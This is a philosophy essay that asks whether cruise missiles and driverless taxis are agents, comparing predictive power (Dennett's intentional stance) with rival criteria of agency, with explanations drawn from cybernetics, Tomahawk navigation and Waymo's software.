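# Are cruise missiles and self-driving cars agents? Predictive power and its rivals as criteria of agency

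## The question and the two machines

In philosophy, an agent is something that can act in pursuit of goals. Adult humans clearly qualify, and most people would say dogs do too. Machines are harder to classify. A cruise missile flies to a particular building and corrects its course on the way. A driverless taxi carries a passenger across a city, brakes for a cyclist and pulls around a parked van. People who watch or build such machines describe them much as they would a pilot or a chauffeur, saying that the missile "is looking for" its target or that the car "thinks" the lane is clear. Whether the missile and the car are agents, or are only described as if they were, depends on what agency requires, and philosophers and engineers disagree about that.

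Insiders often talk this way. TAC Missileers' *USAF Training*, a transcript on a website for US Air Force missile veterans, opens with "The missile knows where it is at all times" and later describes the missile as unsure where it is but sure where it isn't. The transcript sounds partly like a parody of a lecture, but it describes a procedure in which the missile subtracts one position from another to get a deviation, then issues a steering command to reduce it. Waymo (2021), the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, wrote that its software can "remember" a car that has disappeared behind a truck. Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars* explains that the passenger screen is meant to reassure riders that "the car knows where you're going".

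A less comfortable example is from November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction zone, and a day later another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as the Bulgarian newspaper Сега reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). It is natural to say that the three cars thought the road was open. This may be true because some state in each car's computer stood for an open road and caused the car to drive on. Or it may require nothing so definite, and be true as long as this kind of talk lets people predict what the cars will do. A sceptic will answer that it is false either way, since cars have no thoughts, and is only shorthand for a long story about sensors and software. Anyone who wants to know whether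 the car is an agent has to choose between these accounts, and it helps to have some idea of what goes on inside the car.

### How a cruise missile reaches its target

A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead. The best known, the US Navy's Tomahawk, is about 20 feet long and flies a little below the speed of sound. NAVAIR, the naval command that buys it, counts more than 2,300 fired in combat since January 1991 (*Tomahawk*, 2025). The missile typically flies 50 to 100 feet above the ground, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops*, so a position error matters a good deal.

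Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks RTX Raytheon to upgrade navigation, communications, and jam hardening* (2026) lists four methods that the current Tomahawk combines to fix its position. Inertial navigation measures every turn and acceleration and adds them up from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, but small errors accumulate. Satellite navigation (GPS) removes this drift, unless somebody jams the signal. In terrain matching, radar measures how the land rises and falls under the missile, and the computer compares that profile with a stored map. Scene matching takes over near the target. FAS's *BGM-109* describes it as comparing a stored image of the target with the actual view.

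Suppose the inertial system estimates that the missile is over the middle of a valley, but the radar profile best matches the map 200 metres further east. The computer adopts the better-supported position, calculates how far that is from the planned route, moves the fins to steer back towards it, and then repeats the process.

People decide nearly everything else. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, divides the weapon system into the missile, a mission planning centre, and a control system that prepares and launches the missile and can still direct it afterwards. Planners pick the target and the route, and somebody has to load the maps and images before launch. Since 2004, people have also been able to redirect the Block IV version in flight. NAVAIR notes that they can use a satellite link to send it to any of 15 pre-programmed alternate targets or to new GPS coordinates. They can also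 have it circle and wait. The manufacturer, RTX, advertises that the missile can change course instantly "on command", and a person gives that command. In flight, the missile's computer only has to work out where the missile is, how far off course it has strayed, and which correction will bring it back.

Newer versions shift this balance a little. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that the Navy placed a $380.8 million order in January 2026 to convert older missiles to the Block V version, which has better navigation and more resistance to jamming. One Block V variant carries a seeker for moving ships, though NAVAIR still listed it among future capabilities in December 2025. Because a ship keeps moving after the launch, planners cannot store the exact point of impact beforehand, and the missile's onboard sensor has to find the ship. The phrase "looking for its target" therefore describes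 this missile better than one aimed at a building.

### How a self-driving car crosses a city

According to Waymo's *Safety Report* (2020), a human driver has to answer four questions: where am I, what's around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? The company's engineering follows the same order. Before opening its service in an area, Waymo maps the area down to lane markers and kerbs. According to its website, the software matches live sensor data against this map to find the car's exact position on the road. The software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which emits laser pulses and times their return) to identify pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles, signals and signs. It then forecasts several paths that each road user might take and plans the car's trajectory, speed, lane and steering based on those forecasts.

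Much of this now comes from machine learning, in which engineers train the software on examples and on rewards and penalties instead of writing each response by hand. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model with three components. The first fuses the sensor readings for quick reactions. The second is a vision-language model, trained on both images and text, which helps with rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lane beside it may be physically clear, but this component can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. The third component uses the output of the first two to predict what other road users will do and to generate possible trajectories. A separate layer of onboard software checks those trajectories.

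That checking layer poses a small puzzle for the claim that "the car" thinks the lane is clear, since one part may in effect classify the lane as clear while another blocks the manoeuvre. The car also has a second computer that can stop it if the first one fails, and an independent collision-avoidance system that can brake if the main system doesn't respond. People have conflicting thoughts too, so the puzzle doesn't refute the claim, but it does raise the question of which thing the alleged agent is.

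The passenger chooses the destination. Waymo's staff choose the map, the sensors, the service area and what the training rewards. The learning Waymo describes takes place in simulation, partly on cases from earlier drives, and the company releases an improved version only after its safety checks. During the trip, the software determines much more than the missile's does: the route, the lane, the speed, what an object at the kerb is, and whether it is about to move into the road.

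Self-driving cars are well past the demonstration stage. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported that the service operated in 14 cities in September 2026, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* later counted 15 markets and more than 500,000 paid rides a week. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It also gives Waymo's own crash figures, which are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. By the end of the year, according to Сега, Waymo had suspended commercial freeway trips in every market after the California ban, but it continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

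Preventing injuries doesn't make the car an agent, since guard rails also prevent injuries and nobody thinks they have goals. The car's mistake in the construction zone doesn't count against its agency either, because agents make mistakes.

### Three senses of "agency"

Part of the disagreement is verbal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agency in a very broad sense is virtually everywhere, because things that stand in causal relations act on one another. Salt water, for example, acts on iron. Both machines are agents in this sense, but so is anything else that has effects, so this sense is of little use here.

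Philosophers usually mean something much narrower, the capacity for intentional action. The modern form of this standard conception goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On their early view, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and in the simplest version a reason pairs a desire for some end with a belief about how to get it. For example, someone intentionally turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is also her action, but only because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

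Davidson added that the desire and the belief must cause the movement in the right way, and this became the standard theory. He illustrated the need for "in the right way" with a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement that would rid him of the weight, but he did not act, because they did not cause it in the right way. On this theory, a self-driving car is an agent only if it has desires and beliefs that cause its steering in the right way.

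Engineers use a less demanding definition. In artificial intelligence, an agent is typically anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through motors or other devices, towards some objective. A self-driving car's objective might be to balance safety against speed and comfort. Cruise missiles and self-driving cars both clearly meet this definition, and a household thermostat meets some versions of it.

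In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) objects that philosophers' narrow notion of agency excludes every existing artificial system and the broad notion includes them all, so neither captures the differences people see between simple and sophisticated machines. Below, "agency" means the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. This requires more than having effects, but it leaves open whether agency also requires beliefs and desires, consciousness, or anything else.

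### What a criterion of agency might settle

Someone could want a criterion of agency to answer any of at least three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

One question is when it is useful to treat a system as an agent, that is, to predict and explain its behavior from the goals and knowledge we ascribe to it. This is the agency stance, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of it is the intentional stance. A pedestrian at a crossing takes the agency stance when she thinks that the car has seen her and doesn't want to hit her. The stance is useful to her because she knows nothing about the car's software and has two seconds to decide. An engineer with the car's logs may do better without it, so its usefulness depends on who is asking and what they know. People also take the stance very easily. In work from 1944 that the Stanford Encyclopedia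 of Philosophy cites, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers attributed desires and intentions even to animated objects.

Another question is when a system really is an agent. Instrumentalists, who include Dennett according to the encyclopedia, don't think this is a separate question, because they hold that ascribing mental states is appropriate when it supports successful predictions. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, likewise treats agency as a modelling strategy that people choose for its predictive power, and sets aside the search for inherent properties of agents. Realists think the ascription is right only if the system has the right internal states, however well the predictions turn out. The dispute is therefore partly about whether usefulness and truth are the same thing here, and a definition shouldn't settle that in advance.

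The last is whether the system can deserve blame or has a claim to moral concern. Longin connects this closely with agency, writing that if an artificial system counted as an agent, it could be a moral agent and bear responsibility. But agency doesn't seem to be enough for blame, since a dog chasing a rabbit pursues a goal and nobody thinks it wicked. Moral concern doesn't seem to require agency, since a newborn baby can hardly act at all and has as strong a claim to concern as anyone. The California regulator could restrict Waymo's service without any opinion on whether the cars were to blame, and who is legally responsible for the harm a machine does is a separate matter.

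### Conditions, evidence and the rival criteria

People who propose a mark of agency may also differ over whether it is a necessary condition, a sufficient condition or evidence. Nothing can be an agent without meeting a necessary condition, and anything that meets a sufficient condition is an agent. Evidence makes agency more likely without being required for it or guaranteeing it. For example, oxygen is necessary for a fire in a room, and a burning curtain is sufficient. Smoke is only evidence of fire, because stage machines also produce it and some fires burn without it.

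Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language. If he was right, the missile is not an agent, because it has no language. But language is only a necessary condition, so a machine that had it might still lack something else that agency requires.

Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed different criteria in 2009. In their account of "minimal agency", an agent is distinct from its surroundings, actively regulates its interactions with them, and does so by its own norms. Longin presents these conditions as necessary and sufficient, and judges that AI systems meet all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original proposal also requires metabolic self-maintenance, and on that reading no artificial system qualifies. Longin's verdict looks too quick even on his own summary, because he says that the system must generate its own norms but then counts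 this condition as met because programmers gave the system a goal.

Successful prediction can serve more than one of these roles. An instrumentalist may hold that it makes the ascription correct. A realist can treat the same predictions as evidence for the ascription, as some writers on animal minds do when they argue for inner representations in animals where these best explain the behaviour. The two could agree on the outcome of every experiment and still disagree about whether the car is an agent.

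The main candidates are these:

- Predictive power: a system is an agent if a description in terms of goals and knowledge forecasts its behaviour better than the rival descriptions do.
- Inner representation: an agent has inner states that stand for how things are, guide its behaviour in that role, and can be wrong.
- Consciousness: only something that has experiences can act, and the rest is mere movement.
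- Life: agency belongs to organisms, which work to keep themselves in existence.
- Self-chosen goals: an agent has set or endorsed its own ends, where a tool merely has the ends that its makers and users gave it.
- Free will: an agent starts its actions itself, and on the strongest version (agent causation) no chain of events inside it could do the starting instead.
- The soul: agency takes an immaterial soul, which no manufacturer can install.

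## Goal-directed and knowledge-using behaviour

The argument for calling the missile and the car agents starts from their behaviour. Both keep correcting their course until they arrive, and both rely on information that may be mistaken. But a falling rock also arrives somewhere, so anyone who makes this argument has to say how the behaviour of the missile and the car differs from the rock's.

The classic attempt came out of the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for working out where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and an intended state. Wiener and Bigelow wrote a seven-page essay with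 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth that became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed a single way of classifying what machines, animals and people do.

### From movement to prediction

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object through its inputs and outputs and set aside its internal structure. They define "behaviour" as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. This definition covers almost everything, so they narrow it step by step.

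Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, because its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because it uses energy that stays in the air around it. The missile burns fuel it carries and the car runs on stored energy, so both are active.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call active behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo touching a ship's hull would be such a condition. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they think science needs the concept of purpose because human purpose is a physiological fact. When someone lifts a glass of water to her mouth, they write, she chooses the purpose but not which muscles to contract or in what order.

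They argue that not all machines are purposeful. Designers make a roulette wheel precisely so that it has no purpose. A clock serves a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not work towards any final condition. People use guns for definite purposes, but a gun fires just as well at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is "intrinsically purposeful". The difference seems to be that the torpedo's behaviour after launch shows its aim, since it turns when the ship turns, whereas only the gunner's behaviour shows what the gun is for. Because the distinction concerns behaviour rather than types of machine, a clock that corrects itself using a radio time signal would be closer to the torpedo.

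Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal change what the object does along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for this, because information about the frog's movements can't reach the snake's muscles in time. The essay is a little inconsistent here, since it also says that all purposeful behaviour may require feedback, because some signal from the goal has to direct it at some point. That can cover the snake, which saw the frog before it struck, but not the essay's example of a machine that is set to hit a lamp but cannot detect light. By the essay's reasoning about the gun, the aim in that case belongs to whoever set the machine.

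Finally, feedback behaviour can be predictive. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. The cat has to predict only the mouse's path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target also has to predict the stone's path, which Rosenblueth and colleagues call second-order prediction. A missile attacking a building hardly needs to predict where its target will be, because the building doesn't move. A self-driving car pulling out in front of a bus needs second-order prediction, because it has to predict both the bus's path and its own.

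### How feedback steers a torpedo

Suppose that a torpedo homes on the noise of a ship's propellers, with an underwater microphone on each side. If the noise is louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left, and the bigger the difference, the sharper the turn. Say the ship lies 20 degrees to the left and each correction removes half of the remaining error. The error shrinks from 20 degrees to 10, then 5, then 2.5. For a distant target the rule is

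new error = (1 − *k*) × old error,

where *k* is the strength of the correction, here 0.5. The feedback is negative because the correction opposes the error. Positive feedback adds to whatever is already happening, as when a microphone stands too close to its own loudspeaker and the sound builds into a howl. That example comes from *The Engineering of Purpose*, a book chapter on the history of feedback control.

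The torpedo will miss if its corrections are too strong, just as it would with none. With *k* at 2.5, an error of 20 degrees to the left becomes 30 to the right, then 45 to the left, then 67.5 to the right, and the swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that fails like this, and compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further as it gets closer, and the water spills. They also suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in movement. The resemblance alone is weak evidence for that, but it does show that a person and a machine can fail to reach a goal in the same way.

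Feedback also let them defend the word "teleology", which means explanation in terms of ends. Scientists distrusted it because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. In the torpedo, however, the present error causes the present turn, and the eventual hit causes nothing beforehand. They therefore used "teleological" to mean only "controlled by negative feedback", which is probably the most lasting idea in the essay. They pointed out that a fully deterministic machine could be teleological in this sense.

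### Taylor's objections and the car that chases a man

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In a reply to the essay, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that a perfectly static object "behaves" if the things around it are moving, so a boulder in a stream would qualify. He also complained that the essay never defines "correlation". Ordinarily, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and nearly every process leaves an object in some relationship to something.

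The requirement of activity excludes the boulder, but not an empty car that rolls away with its engine running and comes to rest against a tree. The car supplies its own energy and reaches a definite final position relative to the tree, yet nobody would call the tree its goal. The requirement of feedback excludes the car, because it wouldn't have turned if the tree had stood two metres further left. The 1943 definition therefore depends mostly on feedback, and the condition that behaviour be "purposeful" excludes little without it.

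Taylor's more serious complaint was that an observer can't tell which result of a machine's behaviour is its goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo uses up its fuel, makes a noise and hits a ship, and perhaps we call the hit its goal only because we know what navies want. Feedback gives a partial answer here too. The torpedo corrects its course when the ship moves but doesn't correct the amount of noise it makes, and this is true of the torpedo whatever anybody wants.

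Rosenblueth and Wiener answered him in the same year with a question, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. They imagined a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being drove it or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it. They evidently expected the answer "none". If the man dodges behind a lamp post, the car swings round it in either case, so he has good reason to react before he knows who or what is steering.

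They seem to be right about prediction. But when a driver is at the wheel, the purpose of killing the man is the driver's, and nobody attributes it to the car. The question also presupposes that the car has a "clear purpose", which is what Taylor doubted in the case of the mechanism. He could say that the purpose belongs to whoever built the mechanism or released it.

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports the point that a weapon might be organised so that it kills innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. Similarly, a wiring fault might make a torpedo home on the submarine that fired it. Nobody wanted this to happen, but the crew had better assume that the torpedo is coming for them and will turn when they turn. So the designer's intentions don't settle what a machine steers towards. This leaves open whether steering towards something is enough to have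 it as a goal of one's own.

In a further reply, Taylor argued that purpose involves desire and belief. He used "belief" very broadly. On his account, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If that counts as a belief, it isn't obvious why a missile couldn't believe that its map was accurate.

### When the goal is missing

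Suppose a torpedo sets off after a ship that has already left the area. It circles and listens but hears nothing. On the 1943 definition, the torpedo isn't showing feedback behaviour, because no signals come from the goal. Yet it is doing just what it would do if the ship were slightly out of range. People also search for things that aren't there, such as keys they left at the office, and these searches are clearly purposeful. The definition can't be right, because it implies that someone could make a search purposeless by secretly removing the thing searched for.

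Tugby treats this as part of a wider "problem of failure" for theories that define goal-directedness by patterns of behaviour. He borrows an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat might be waiting for a mouse, but its crouching fits equally well with waiting for a bird. An obvious repair is to consider what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. It would have gone after the mouse, just as the torpedo would have turned if a ship had come within range.

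Tugby argues that the obvious versions of this repair either run into counterexamples or become empty. A torpedo with a jammed rudder wouldn't turn towards a ship, though its guidance system might still be sending the commands to turn. One can add "unless something prevents it", but then any failure can be explained away and the definition excludes very little. This leads him to explore the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of some complex systems, which can't be reduced to a list of what they would do. Even where the repair works, it may pick out a different goal from the one we expect. The torpedo would also chase a decoy that made propeller noises, so the test suggests that its goal is a noise, while its makers would say a ship.

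The cruise missile suggests another way to explain how behaviour can be directed at a missing goal. For most of its flight, the missile receives no signal from the target building and steers by a route stored in its computer's memory. If the building had been demolished that morning, the missile would behave the same way until scene matching began near the target. It can steer towards a missing building because it is guided by a stored specification, which still exists. In 1917, long before cybernetics, Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. A definition like this can account for missing goals, since someone can expect to find a ship that has sailed.

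Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to classify behaviour without looking inside the object, but this solution relies on a stored route, which is inside it.

### A marble in a bowl

Any definition of goal-directed behaviour should be tested on a marble in a bowl. A marble released anywhere on the rim rolls down, overshoots the lowest point, rolls back, and settles at the bottom after a few swings. If someone flicks it away, it returns. Near the bottom, the force on it is roughly −*c* × *x*, where *x* is its distance from the lowest point and *c* is a constant. The force is therefore proportional to the "error" and acts against it, as the torpedo's rudder does. A definition that counts the marble as goal-directed for this reason is too broad to be of much interest.

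The 1943 scheme excludes the marble at the first step, because the marble's energy comes from whoever lifted it to the rim, which makes its behaviour passive. The marble should be excluded, but apparently not for this reason. If it had a small motor and a tilt sensor that made it drive downhill, it would count as active, but having its own power doesn't seem to be the difference between seeking the bottom and merely ending up there.

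Tugby sets out two conditions that many later writers used. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes to stay on course for the outcome. The marble is plastic, but its persistence is doubtful. It returns to the lowest point after a flick, but if someone glues a ring of matchsticks around that point, the marble may come to rest against them permanently, even though a short climb would take it to the bottom. A falcon flies around such obstacles. A torpedo may also get stuck, for example in a net, so persistence is a matter of degree, and the marble can cope with only a narrow range of disturbances.

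From here on, goal-directed behaviour means behaviour that adjusts as circumstances change so that the system still reaches the same end. The missile and the car clearly qualify, while the marble barely does, if at all.

The motorised marble also differs from the ordinary one in that it can act on false information about the slope. A lump of lead stuck to one side of its tilt sensor will make it drive part of the way up the wall and stop where the sensor reads "level". The slope pushes the ordinary marble directly, with nothing in between carrying information that could be false.

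### What knowledge adds

Knowledge-using behaviour is guided by stored or sensed information about the world, and this information can be wrong. The term departs a little from ordinary English, in which nobody can know something false. Philosophers would say "believes" where engineers say that a machine "knows" its position, but the possibility of error matters more than the choice of word.

The definition is easy to meet. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains feedback with a toilet cistern, in which a float sinks as the water falls, opens a valve, and closes it again as the tank refills. If the float leaks and sits too low, the valve stays open although the tank is full. One could say, at a stretch, that the cistern then has false information about its water level. The missile is a better case because it stores information, combines it with what its sensors measure, and uses it hundreds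 of miles from where it was collected. It can therefore go wrong in much more specific ways.

Suppose that a missile is flying north along its planned route with its satellite signal jammed. Its stored map covers three parallel strips of ground, 200 metres apart, and the route runs along the middle one. Since the survey, a mine has dumped a heap of waste there. The radar measures four heights along the missile's path, and the computer looks for the strip that fits them best by adding up the differences:

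| Strip on the stored map | Heights on the map (m) | Heights measured by radar (m) | Total difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 40, 55, 70, 60 | 40, 55, 68, 60 | 2 |
| Middle | 40, 50, 45, 60 | 40, 55, 68, 60 | 28 |
| Eastern | 40, 45, 30, 50 | 40, 55, 68, 60 | 58 |

The western strip fits best, so the computer calculates that the missile is 200 metres west of its route and steers it 200 metres east. The missile was actually on course, so unless another navigation method corrects the mistake, it will pass 200 metres east of its target.

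Every part of the missile works as intended, and the missile misses because it is still steering for the target using a false map. Anyone who knew both the map and the terrain could have predicted the direction and size of the miss. If the missile were loaded with a different false map, in which today's heights for the middle strip appear under the eastern one, it would miss by 200 metres to the west. A jammed fin would also make it miss, but would pull it the same way whichever map was loaded. So if changing only the information changes the failure to match, that is good evidence that the information is guiding the behaviour.

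Cars can make mistakes of this kind about what other drivers will do. On 14 February 2016, a self-driving Lexus that Google was testing in Mountain View, California, tried to get around some sandbags in a wide lane. It struck the side of a city bus as it moved back towards the centre of the lane. The car was doing 2 miles per hour and the bus 15, according to CBS News' *DMV*, and nobody was hurt. Shepardson (2016) wrote in *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash* that the vehicle and its test driver "believed" the bus would slow down or let the car continue. Google's statement, as quoted in BBC's *Google self-driving car hits a bus*, attributes the belief to the driver: "our test driver believed the bus was going to slow or stop".

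The car resembled the one Rosenblueth and Wiener had imagined in 1950, except that it had both a driver and a mechanism on board. If Shepardson's wording is right, the driver and the mechanism made the same mistake, and the same explanation covers both. Each was trying to get past the sandbags without a collision and expected the bus to give way, so pulling out made sense. But the crash alone is weaker evidence of a false forecast than the missile's 200-metre miss, because a car that had failed to detect the bus would also have hit it. To tell a false forecast from a failure of detection, an engineer would have to check whether the software had registered the bus and what path it had forecast, or replay the scene with a forecast that the bus would keep going and see whether the car waited.

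### The argument for the agency stance

The numbered steps below give the case for treating the missile and the car as agents, and then for saying that they are agents. Each rival criterion conflicts with a particular step.

1. The missile and the car show goal-directed and knowledge-using behaviour.
2. When a system behaves in this way, a description in terms of goals and knowledge predicts what it will do better than rival descriptions do, given what the observer knows and can compute.
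3. If such a description predicts better than its rivals, the system really has the goals and the knowledge that the description ascribes to it. *Defenders of inner representation deny this.*
4. Those goals are the system's own, even if other people put them there. *Defenders of life and of self-chosen goals deny this.*
5. Anything that acts on goals and knowledge of its own is an agent. *Defenders of consciousness, free will and the soul deny this.*
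6. So the missile and the car are agents.

The first two premises are enough to justify the agency stance, and instrumentalists and realists disagree about premise 3. A realist about inner representation rejects it, but she may still call the missile an agent if she examines its internal workings and decides that its stored map really represents the ground.

People who reject premise 4 can accept that the missile uses a map to steer towards a target, but say that the target matters only to those who launched it. Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology who criticised cybernetics, held a similar view. People who think agency requires consciousness might instead object to premise 3, if they think that nothing can want or believe anything without having experiences.

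Each rival criterion is compatible with premise 2, but the premise could still be false because it is a claim about which of several descriptions gives the best predictions.

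## Predictive power as the criterion

Whether a description in terms of goals and knowledge predicts better depends on what it is compared with. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) compares it with two alternatives, using the example of a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to know its next move.

She could take the physical stance, starting from the machine's physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the effects of her keystrokes through the circuits to the printed reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it in practice. From the design stance, she ignores the materials and assumes that every part does its job. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions to work out the move. People do this all the time with simpler things. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) points out that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing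 whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips.

From the intentional stance, she works out the most rational move, given the aims and rules of chess and what the machine knows about the board, and expects the machine to make it. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex even for their designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was her best hope of predicting their moves. It rarely singles out one move, but usually only half a dozen or so of the many legal moves have any merit, so it still rules out most of them.

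### How to ascribe beliefs and desires

Anyone can explain any behaviour by inventing enough odd beliefs and wishes, so the intentional stance needs rules. Dennett's basic rule is to ascribe the beliefs that the system ought to have, given its situation. In practice, these are the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. A woman at a party could count the guests wearing glasses, but she normally has no reason to, so we don't assume she knows the number.

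Attributing a false belief to someone requires a special explanation of how it arose, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is nearby, and that he seems to see a snake.

One likewise ascribes the desires that the system ought to have. People's desires start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and extend to whatever they think is the best means to these. A machine's desires have to come from its purpose. The last step is to assume that the system will act rationally given its beliefs and desires. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate if the system performs badly.

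We cannot predict behaviour from a belief or a desire alone. If a man stands under a tree, this is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett avoids this apparent vicious circle by applying the basic rule again. People and animals generally have the beliefs and desires that they ought to have in their circumstances, so we can start from the circumstances. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its training.

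### A car meets a blocked road

Suppose a driverless taxi is taking a passenger along a narrow street at 12 metres per second, about 27 miles per hour. A fallen tree blocks both lanes 40 metres ahead. Just before the tree, a side street leads off to the right.

A physicist who takes the physical stance needs the car's speed and the grip of its tyres. Once the brakes are on, the stopping distance is

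distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration).

On a dry road, the car decelerates at 6 metres per second squared and stops in 12 metres. On ice, it decelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs 48 metres to stop, and slides into the tree. But the physicist would find it much harder to predict whether the car will brake. She would need to know the state of every transistor and the light entering every camera, and the prediction would take far more measurements and computing time than she has.

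An engineer who takes the design stance needs to know how the car is meant to respond. Suppose its software stops the car ten metres short of anything that covers the whole road, waits ten seconds in case the obstacle moves, and then looks for another route. The engineer predicts a stop, a ten-second wait and a right turn. She will be wrong if mud covers a sensor or the road is icy, because she assumes that everything works as designed. She may also not know the design well enough. Much of a current Waymo car's behaviour comes from machine learning, so there may be no instruction about fallen trees to look up.

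A cyclist behind the taxi takes the intentional stance. She needs to know only what the car can detect and roughly what it is for. The car ought to believe that a tree blocks the street and that the side street is open, and it ought to want to deliver its passenger without hitting anything. So she predicts that it will slow down and turn right. She can't predict the ten-second wait, but she would make the same prediction if the taxi came from another manufacturer, if a human were driving it, or if a flood blocked the street instead of a tree.

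Her prediction fails if the car's information or design is worse than it should be. If its map wrongly marks the side street as closed, the car will stay where it is, and she can explain this by ascribing a false belief to it. But if the map is right and the software can't change the route, she would have to say that the car knows the way round, wants to arrive, and still doesn't move. That makes no sense from the intentional stance, so she would need to ask the engineer why the car stays put.

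The basic recipe failed to predict that three Waymo cars would drive into a construction zone. The cars ought to have believed that the road was closed, and anyone who ascribed that belief to them would have predicted that they would stay out. To predict the mistake, an observer would have needed to know how the cars could miss the closure.

People can switch stances depending on the task. Dennett recommended the intentional stance for someone playing against the computer, the design stance for someone redesigning it, and the physical stance for someone repairing it. Similarly, a mechanic replacing the taxi's brake pads doesn't need to attribute desires to it.

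### The modest claim and the strong claim

None of this shows that the taxi has beliefs. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that predictive success justifies using the stance. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and added that this doesn't mean it really has them. One could call the beliefs "belief-analogues" instead and make the same predictions. The decision to adopt the stance, he wrote, "is pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong".

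He also thought intentional explanations were incomplete, because they take rationality for granted. He compared them to loans. A scientist who says that one part of the brain sends a "message" to another has borrowed some intelligence, because something has to understand the message. To repay the loan, she has to describe a mechanism that does the job without a little man inside it. "The car saw the tree" is the same kind of loan. Engineers can repay much of it by describing the sensors and the software, though perhaps less of it where the software was produced by training.

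In *True Believers*, Dennett makes the much stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The predictions must be reliable and numerous, but nothing more is required. A system has a particular belief if the most predictive interpretation of the system includes that belief. So if the most predictive interpretation of the taxi includes the belief that a tree blocks the street, the taxi believes it, and no discovery about its internal workings could show otherwise. The claim is about belief, but it extends to agency, because an intentional system is by definition one that we can predict by supposing that it acts on its beliefs to further its goals.

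One can consistently accept the modest claim and reject the strong one, so the strong claim needs its own argument. Navigators, for example, find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. The method works very well, but none of them thinks the sphere exists.

### The argument for the strong claim

Dennett did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

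1. There is no principled line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that we merely find it handy to treat as if they did.
2. How well the intentional strategy works on a system is an objective fact.
3. The strategy works reliably on a wide range of behaviour only if the system has a rich inner organisation that fits its surroundings.
4. Only its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system could make an inner state a representation.
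5. So all there is to being a believer is being a system whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts.

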